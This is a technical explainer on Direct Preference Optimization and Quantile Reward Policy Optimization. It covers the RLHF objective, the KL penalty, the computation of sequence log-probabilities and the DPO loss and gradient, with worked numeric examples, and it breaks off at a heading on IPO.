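# Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO): training on the log-probability of whole completions

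## Language models, preferences and the objective being optimized

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model, which means continuing to train a model that already writes fluent text so that it gives better answers. Both raise or lower the probability that the model assigns to an entire answer, and both compare that probability with the one assigned by a frozen copy of the model.

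*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. DPO needs no separate network to score answers, and the model generates no text while it trains. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduced QRPO, which trains on single answers, each with a numerical score. QRPO converts the score into a rank among the frozen model's answers to the same prompt, then uses that rank to compute how far the answer's log-probability should move.

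Both methods descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they inherit its data and its objective.

### Tokens and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. The text being answered is the prompt, and the drawn tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, are the completion.

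Since the model assigns a probability to each next token, it also assigns one to every possible completion of a prompt. When researchers treat the model in training as a probability distribution over completions, they call it a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. They write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives completion $y$ after prompt $x$.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This teaches the model a great deal, but prediction is the wrong objective for an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model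 should have information about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first correction. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model on these demonstrations, still by next-token prediction. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 training prompts at this stage. A demonstration gives one good answer but no information about which other answers would be worse, and somebody competent has to write it. It is often easier to have people choose the better of two existing answers.

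### Preference data from people and from AI judges

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two completions, one of which a judge has marked as better. That one is called the chosen completion, and the other is called the rejected completion. Ouyang and colleagues collected several pairs at a time by asking a labeler to rank between four and nine completions of the same prompt. A ranking of four completions yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Their comparison data covered about 33,000 training prompts.

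Such labels are noisy. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about which completion was better 72.6% of the time. The labels also reflect the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to human values in general.

Much preference data now comes from AI judges, as in two public datasets that Matrenok and colleagues used in their experiments. In UltraFeedback, models of varying ability wrote four completions per prompt and GPT-4 scored them. The completion with the highest overall score became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. In Magpie-Air, a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote five completions per prompt, a scoring network named ArmoRM rated them, and the best and worst formed the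 pair. In both datasets the judge produced numerical scores, but the pair keeps only their order and not the size of the difference between them. This loss of information is one of the main reasons for QRPO.

### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, then fits a reward model to preference data, then optimizes the policy against that reward model. The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a completion and outputs one number, the reward.

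To get from pairs to numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It states that the probability of one completion beating another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

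Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward of completion $y$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If the first completion has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and the first should win $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$ of comparisons. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 103 and 102 would predict the same 73%. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt. This makes DPO possible, but it is a small nuisance for RLHF, which Ouyang and colleagues handled by shifting the rewards until the human demonstrations scored zero on average.

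The Bradley-Terry model also restricts what preferences can look like, because it assumes that one hidden reward underlies all the judgments. If most labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce those preferences.

Fitting the reward model is then an ordinary classification problem. Developers usually take the supervised fine-tuned model, put a layer on top that outputs a single number, and minimize

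$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen completion and $y_l$ the rejected one. When the network scores the chosen completion 1 higher, the loss for that pair is 0.31. When it scores the rejected one 1 higher, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores toward the right order.

The resulting reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Much higher accuracy was hardly possible, given how often the labelers disagreed with each other. Still, the rest of RLHF depends on the reward model, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained one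 can greatly affect the resulting policy.

The last step adjusts the policy so that its completions earn high rewards. Developers use reinforcement learning for this, because the policy produces text by drawing discrete tokens and plain gradient descent cannot pass a gradient through the draw. They most often choose proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO samples completions from the current policy and makes each one more probable if its reward is above the estimate of an additional network, the critic, and less probable if it is below. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each completion's reward with the average reward of a group of completions that the policy wrote for the same prompt.

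### The objective and its penalty

Left to maximize reward alone, the policy would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to score highest. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen model that is usually the policy as it was before this training stage:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

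The first term is the average reward of the policy's completions. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to it.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert writes it as the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a completion to the reference model's, averaged over completions drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every completion and positive otherwise. Because the average is over the policy's own completions, the penalty is heaviest when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write.

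In a simple example of the trade-off, a prompt has only two possible completions, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%.

| Policy's probability for the better completion | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, beta = 0.1 | Objective, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
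| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

With beta at 1, the best policy stops at 73%, because beyond that point the divergence penalty would grow faster than the reward. With beta at 0.1, the best policy reaches almost 100%. A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model, which means that it can also over-optimize, as Lambert notes.

The penalty is used first to limit over-optimization. A reward model is trained on a limited set of completions, in most pipelines generated by the supervised fine-tuned model, and it is accurate only on similar text. A policy that strays far enough from such text will produce completions whose high scores reflect the reward model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to InstructGPT's training to limit this. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves diversity. Without it, the best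 policy puts all its probability on the single completion with the highest reward, even if a hundred others are nearly as good.

PPO, GRPO, DPO and QRPO all start from this objective, though QRPO replaces $r$ with its rank-based score. PPO and GRPO approach the optimum by trial and error, while DPO and QRPO fit the policy to the objective's exact solution.

### Offline, off-policy and on-policy data

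PPO and GRPO need new completions from the policy before each gradient step, but DPO and QRPO can train on completions from any source, because the exact solution specifies a probability for every completion. The source still affects how well training works in practice, and Matrenok and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

Offline data consists of completions from another source, such as people or a stronger model. Matrenok and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. Magpie-Air is offline data for both because a different model wrote its completions. Off-policy data comes from the reference model before training begins. For the chat experiments, they created it by keeping each dataset's prompts and sampling six new completions per prompt from the model they were about to train. On-policy data comes from the current policy during training,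 so the completions change as the policy does.

Other authors define these terms differently. Rafailov and colleagues describe a DPO pipeline that samples both completions from the reference model, and they call the resulting dataset offline, although it is off-policy in the terms above. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) distinguishes only between offline methods, which use fixed datasets, and online methods, while *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) divides preference data into on-policy and off-policy. A result about "off-policy DPO" in one paper may therefore concern data that another paper would call offline.

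Offline data can suffer from distribution shift, because the training completions may be ones that the model would rarely generate. A common remedy is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this for building a reference model when the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, and Matrenok and colleagues ran all their chat experiments both with and without it.

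No regime is best for every task. In the *SIMPLEMIX* experiments, DPO did better with on-policy data on mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, and better with off-policy data on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A balanced mixture did better than either source alone. Large training pipelines can also combine features of both regimes. According to Matrenok and colleagues, the Llama 3 developers ran several rounds of DPO with beta at 0.1, updating the reference model and sampling new completions from it in each round. The data is off-policy within a round, but over the whole run it lags the policy by one round.

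## The log-probability of a completion and how it is computed

DPO and QRPO can train on completions from any source because a language model can score text it did not generate. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would generate exactly that text after the prompt. Both methods compute this score with the policy and with the reference model, and train on the difference.

### From token probabilities to one number

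A language model outputs probabilities for the next token only. The chain rule of probability turns these into the probability of a whole completion: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. For a completion $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the completion before position $t$. The equation involves no approximation, but the product is awkward to compute. After a few hundred factors it can fall below $10^{-45}$, the smallest positive value that an ordinary 32-bit number can hold. Taking logarithms replaces the product with a sum:

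$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the sequence log-probability. Its terms are natural logarithms of numbers no greater than 1, so none of them is positive. A token with a probability of 90% contributes -0.11, and one with a probability of 1% contributes -4.61.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes the computation step by step, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) contains a working version:

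1. Join the prompt and the completion into one sequence. Add padding, which is meaningless filler, so that all sequences in the batch have the same length.
2. Run the model over the sequence once. At every position it outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Apply the log-softmax at each position. This subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits from each logit, $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and so turns the logits into log-probabilities.
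4. At each position, pick out the log-probability of the token that comes next in the sequence. The value for the first completion token therefore sits at the last position of the prompt. The output at the final position predicts a token beyond the end of the sequence, and the program discards it.
5. Multiply by a mask that is 1 for completion tokens and 0 for prompt and padding.
6. Add up what remains.

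One pass is enough because every token is already there, whereas generating text takes a pass for each new token.

The mask removes the prompt because the formula uses the probability of the completion given the prompt. Roitman warns that without this step the model would optimize the likelihood of the prompt, and the effective beta would be wrong. This is a real risk for QRPO, but the error would be harmless in standard DPO, because both completions in a pair follow the same prompt and the prompt's contribution cancels when the loss subtracts one completion's term from the other's.

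### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the completion is "It is Canberra." With invented probabilities, and with "Canberra" as a single token, the computation looks like this:

| Token | Policy: probability | Policy: log | Reference: probability | Reference: log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 25% | -1.39 | 20% | -1.61 | +0.22 |
| is | 90% | -0.11 | 90% | -0.11 | 0.00 |
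| Canberra | 80% | -0.22 | 50% | -0.69 | +0.47 |
| . | 60% | -0.51 | 70% | -0.36 | -0.15 |
| end of sequence | 60% | -0.51 | 50% | -0.69 | +0.18 |
| **Whole completion** | 6.5% | **-2.74** | 3.2% | **-3.46** | **+0.72** |

The number at the bottom right is the log-ratio, the policy's sequence log-probability minus the reference model's:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

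A log-ratio of 0.72 means the policy is about twice as likely as the reference model to give this answer ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$). A negative log-ratio would mean the policy is less likely than the reference model to give it.

The end-of-sequence token belongs in the sum because stopping is part of the answer. The first four rows alone give the probability that the policy's answer *begins* with "It is Canberra.", which is 10.8%. Some of those answers continue with text about Sydney or the parliament building. The policy stops at this point 60% of the time, and 60% of 10.8% is the 6.5% in the table. The RLHF objective compares distributions over finished answers, so it requires the 6.5% figure. Including the end-of-sequence token also lets training directly influence where answers end.

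A program can easily remove the end-of-sequence token by accident. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, this token doubles as padding when a model has no padding token. A mask that removed every occurrence of it would remove the real ending along with the padding, so the mask has to select tokens by position.

### A small difference between large numbers

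Real completions are much longer than five tokens. If the average token contributes -0.5 (a probability of about 61%), a 40-token answer has a sequence log-probability of -20 and a 400-token answer has one of -200, which is a probability of about $10^{-87}$. Even a good answer can have a probability this small, because there are enormously many ways to word a good answer of that length and each gets a tiny share.

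The raw log-probability mostly reflects how long the text is and how predictable its wording is. These properties affect both models' values in much the same way, so subtracting the reference model's value from the policy's removes most of their effect, though not all of the effect of length. Roitman gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a 10-year-old. The chosen answer, about two magic coins, has a log-probability of -15.3 under the policy and -16.1 under the reference model. The rejected answer, a textbook definition, has -12.8 and -12.5. The policy is still about twelve times as likely to give the definition as the coin answer, but the reference model favored the definition even more strongly. The log-ratios are +0.8 for the coin answer and -0.3 for the definition, so training has moved the policy in the right direction.

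The subtraction also makes the computation sensitive to rounding, because the two numbers can be in the hundreds while their difference may be only about 1. By default, Hugging Face's trainer uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so storing sequence log-probabilities of that size in this format would turn a log-ratio of 0.72 into 0 or 1. NVIDIA's code converts the logits to 32-bit numbers before the log-softmax, and does the same in its loss for PPO and GRPO, where a comment gives "potential numerical instability" as the reason. The conversion reduces rounding error in the later steps, but it cannot restore digits that the network has already rounded away.

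Errors that are negligible for one token can add up over a completion. If the two passes disagree by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, the log-ratio of a 400-token completion is off by 4. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel and leave an error of around 0.2. Dropout would add far more noise because it switches off random parts of a network during training, so two passes through the same model would give different results. Hugging Face's trainer disables it in both models by default. When training starts from the reference model, the policy and the reference model are identical before the first update, so any nonzero log-ratio at that point indicates a remaining error.

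### Every token gets the same coefficient

In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO, the loss function receives one log-probability per completion from each model. By that point the program has added up the tokens, and the loss cannot depend on how the total came about. This determines what the gradient looks like. Write $s$ for the policy's sequence log-probability and $L$ for the loss. Then

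$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The factor in front of the sum has no index $t$, so every token in the completion gets the same coefficient. In QRPO, where the loss is a squared error, the coefficient is proportional to the distance between beta times the log-ratio and its target. In DPO it depends on both completions, and has the same size but opposite signs for the chosen and the rejected one. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, as Lambert points out in deriving the DPO gradient, so they have no gradient of their own. They affect the update only by changing the coefficient.

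Suppose a judge preferred "It is Canberra." because it names the right city. The word "Canberra" made the answer good, but "It", "is" and the full stop get the same coefficient. How far each token moves also depends on its probability, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. In the example, that derivative is 0.75 for "It", 0.20 for "Canberra" and 0.10 for "is". The opening word gets the strongest push because the policy gave it the lowest probability, which has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

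Training on pairs corrects this only where both completions start with the same words. If the rejected completion is "It is Sydney.", the words "It is" have the same context in both completions, so their gradients cancel exactly and the update begins at the name of the city. Long completions usually diverge within a few words, and after that no gradients cancel exactly. Training then pushes down the probability of every later token in the rejected completion, including those in true sentences. The policy needs many examples to learn which tokens matter. Across those examples, training pushes a phrase mostly up if it appears mainly in good answers, and both up and down if it is equally common in good and bad ones.

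Supervised fine-tuning does not pick out the important tokens either. Its loss is the negative average of the same token log-probabilities over all the completion tokens in a batch. NVIDIA's code computes this average by dividing by the total number of tokens, whereas for DPO it keeps a separate sum for each completion. In supervised fine-tuning, each token therefore has a fixed coefficient of $-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of completion tokens in the batch. The update to "It" depends on the policy's prediction at that position, not on the probability of "Canberra" two words later. In DPO and QRPO, each token's coefficient depends on the log-ratio of the whole completion. If an update made "Canberra" nearly certain, the log-ratio would rise and the coefficient of "It" would change.

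The coupling also makes DPO and QRPO examples harder to split than supervised fine-tuning examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can split a long demonstration in two, keep the earlier text as context for the second half, and get the same total gradient. DPO and QRPO use the log-probability of the whole completion, and half a completion gives only part of that sum.

### Compute and memory

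A DPO example contains two completions, and the policy and the reference model both have to process each of them. Only the policy needs a backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. For completions of equal length, a supervised example therefore takes as much computation as three forward passes, a QRPO example four and a DPO example eight. Before training, QRPO also has to sample completions from the reference model to work out the ranks.

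The reference model also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights occupy about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 140 GB for one with 70 billion. Developers can avoid storing a second copy by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The original weights stay frozen, so the program can switch off the added ones to recover the reference model.

The logits also use a lot of memory, though this is less obvious. The log-softmax needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, although the program keeps only one value per position. Hugging Face's defaults allow eight pairs per GPU and 1,024 tokens per sequence. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, the logits of a full batch take up 8.4 GB in 32-bit format. The log-softmax can need another 8.4 GB to produce 16 log-probabilities, one for each completion.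 Hugging Face also supports Liger Kernel, a set of specialized GPU routines, and says it cuts memory use by 60%.

Since the reference model never changes, a program can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training, save them and remove the model from memory. For 100,000 pairs, the saved file needs to hold only 200,000 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte. Computing them in advance also saves computation if training goes through the data several times, because the reference model processes each completion only once. Matrenok and colleagues include this step in the QRPO algorithm, and Hugging Face's DPO trainer offers it as an option.

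Estimates of the memory saved by removing the reference model are rough. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the reduction in peak memory at 50%. Roitman expects the available memory to double, enough to raise the batch on an 80 GB GPU from one or two pairs to between four and eight. Both estimates would be about right if the policy and the reference model took up equal space, but in full fine-tuning the policy usually takes up much more. With the common Adam optimizer, the policy's weights, gradients and running averages take about 16 bytes per parameter, while the frozen reference model takes two. Removing the reference model then frees only about a ninth of the memory the two models occupy, plus the memory used by its logits.

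Precomputing also requires the data and the reference model to stay fixed. Hugging Face's trainer does not allow it with streamed datasets, a reference model that changes during training, or Liger Kernel. Precomputing cannot be used for on-policy training either, because the reference model has to score each new batch.

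## How DPO turns two log-probabilities into a loss

For each preference pair, DPO needs the sequence log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions under both the policy and the reference model. The loss is a short formula in these four numbers. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the RLHF objective exactly, then rearranging the solution to remove the need for a reward model and reinforcement learning.

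### The optimal policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that every completion has a known reward. The RLHF objective is then to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the average reward minus the penalty, with the KL divergence written out as an average of log-ratios. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

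$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{u(y)} \right], \qquad u(y) = e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The expression on the left would be a KL divergence if the denominator, $u$, were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values over all completions do not add up to 1. Their sum is called the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

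Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ produces a proper distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy affects only the first term, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Its probability for each completion is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all completions sum to 1.

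In the earlier example, two completions had rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gave each a probability of 50%. With beta at 1, $Z$ is $0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$, and the better completion gets $0.5e / 1.86 \approx 73\%$, which matches the optimum found earlier. With beta at 0.1, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds of the better completion by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

This step assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network can only approximate $\pi^*$. It also requires the reference model to give every completion a probability above zero. Language models meet this condition in principle because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

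Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, points out a further assumption, that $Z(x)$ is finite. This sum may be infinite unless completions have a maximum length or the reward decays with length. Suppose each additional token adds 0.01 to the reward, beta is 0.1, and the reference model is equally likely to stop at every token. If the reference model's answers average eleven tokens or more, $e^{r/\beta}$ grows faster with length than the probability of a long answer shrinks, so the sum diverges. In practice, developers cap the length of completions, which keeps $Z(x)$ finite.

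### From the policy back to the reward

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than $10^{510}$ possible completions of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them and over every other length. Even estimating it is expensive. The formula itself was known from earlier work in reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

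$$r(x, y) = \beta\, \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\rho^*(y)$ is the optimal policy's log-ratio for the completion.

The first term, beta times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The second term is the same for every completion of the prompt. In the two-completion example with beta at 1, the log-ratios under the optimal policy are +0.38 and -0.62. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.62, recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

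Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, since inserting that reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ returns the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that for any reward function, exactly one policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This difference doesn't affect preferences between completions of the same prompt. Training can therefore search over policies instead of reward functions and still represent the same preferences, provided that the policy can be any distribution.

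### Substituting into the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model now enters as an assumption about the judges. It uses only the difference between two rewards. Both completions answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, \rho^*(y_1) - \beta\, \rho^*(y_2) \big)$$

If the two completions answered different prompts, the constants would differ and the intractable sum would remain.

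The last step is maximum likelihood. The optimal policy is unknown, but the judges' choices are in the dataset, so training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that makes those choices most probable. Averaged over all pairs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\, \rho(y_w) - \beta\, \rho(y_l), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

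Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio and $m$ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one. The formula is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward replacing a separate network's score. DPO fits a reward to the preferences as RLHF does, but the language model that defines this reward is already optimal for it, so DPO doesn't need a reinforcement learning step.

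Maximum likelihood recovers $\pi^*$ only if there is enough data and the data cover the completions the policy might write. The loss contains no term for completions outside the data.

Rafailov and colleagues extend the same derivation to rankings by replacing Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge picks the best completion from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a completion is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The partition function cancels here too, so a developer can train on a whole ranking without splitting it into pairs.

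### When no reward fits the preferences

Circular preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, and consistently ordered preferences can too. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of preferring one completion to the probability of preferring the other. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so for any three completions A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must add up to zero.

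Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each time by 73% to 27%. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to 73%, so A's reward must be 1 above B's, and B's must be 1 above C's. A's reward is then 2 above C's, which predicts that 88% of judges will prefer A to C, but only 73% do. If each pair is compared equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when the predictions are about 66% for the first two pairs and 80% for A over C. A larger model would not reduce this part of the error, which Wills and colleagues show depends only on the preferences.

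Switching to RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model would not help either. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and this form of RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. That condition often fails, which is the basis of their main objection to DPO.

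### A worked pair

Suppose that partway through training, with beta at 0.1, the two models assign these log-probabilities to a pair:

| Completion | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | -120 | -118 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | -95 | -99 | -4 | -0.4 |

The margin is 0.2 - (-0.4) = 0.6. The logistic function maps this to 0.646, so the implicit reward predicts that a judge would prefer the chosen completion about 65% of the time. The loss is $-\log 0.646 \approx 0.44$.

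At the start of training, the policy is normally a copy of the reference model. Both log-ratios are then 0 for every pair, so the margin is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. The loss is therefore $-\log 0.5 = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ for any data and any beta. A run that begins with a noticeably different loss either has an error in its log-probabilities or uses a reference model other than the initial policy. Hugging Face's trainer uses the initial policy as the reference model unless the developer supplies another.

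A fall in loss from 0.69 to 0.58 can be the largest possible on new data. If judges choose the better completion 73% of the time, even a perfect prediction of that percentage has an average loss of 0.58. A training loss far below this minimum means that the policy has also fitted the noise in the labels.

DPO counts this pair as correctly ranked even though the rejected completion is still more probable than the chosen one under the policy. The rejected completion is $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model, and $e^{19}$ (about 180 million) times as probable under the policy. Training has reduced the ratio by a factor of $e^6$ (roughly 400), and the difference of 6 between the log-ratios is the logarithm of that factor.

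Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of pairs in which the chosen completion has the higher implicit reward, and this pair would count as a success. Wills and colleagues study almost the same quantity, with half credit for ties, which they call contextual preference accuracy. They warn that a high value does not mean the policy writes better text. The policy may still assign a higher probability to the rejected completion, as it does here, and both completions may have become less probable.

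### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Only the policy's log-probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

Gradient descent moves along the negative of this gradient, so the part in brackets pushes the chosen completion's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the weight of the pair. Here $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the judge prefers the rejected completion.

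| Margin, with beta = 0.1 | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| -3.0 | 3.05 | 0.095 |
| -0.6 | 1.04 | 0.065 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 (the worked pair) | 0.44 | 0.035 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A pair that the policy ranks badly wrong has nearly twice the weight it had at the start, while a pair with a wide correct margin has almost none. For the worked pair, the weight is 0.035. (The derivation in the appendix to the DPO paper swaps the completions inside the weight, which would make correctly ranked pairs count most. The formula in the paper's main text is right.)

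Without this weight, the reference model would have no influence. Training would raise the preferred completion's log-probability and lower the rejected one's with constant force, and nothing would keep the policy near its starting point. Since a log-probability has no lower limit, the rejected completion's could keep falling indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline called "unlikelihood", and on summarization the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

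### What beta does

In the RLHF objective, beta multiplies an explicit penalty. The DPO loss has no such term. Beta instead sets how far the log-ratios have to move apart to produce a given margin, and so how far the policy must depart from the reference model before the weight fades. Here is the worked pair again, with the same log-probabilities but different values of beta:

| Beta | Margin | Loss | Weight | Difference in log-ratios needed to predict a 90% preference |
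|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.005 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.035 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.2 |

With beta at 1, the policy has already moved further than a 90% preference would justify, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. With beta at 0.01, the loss on the pair has barely fallen, so training would keep separating the two completions for a long time. As in RLHF, a larger beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

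The size of the weight is a less reliable guide to the effect of beta. The weight is half of beta at the start of training, so a larger beta gives larger gradients at first, but they shrink toward zero sooner. Optimizers such as RMSprop remove much of this initial difference by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, with a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

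Lambert calls the final KL distance in DPO "static" because the dataset and beta together fix the solution that training moves toward. Online reinforcement learning instead applies the KL penalty to newly sampled completions, and some implementations adjust its strength during the run. How close a DPO run gets to its solution also depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training, which matter a great deal if the solution is infinitely far away.

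### Near-certain preferences and IPO

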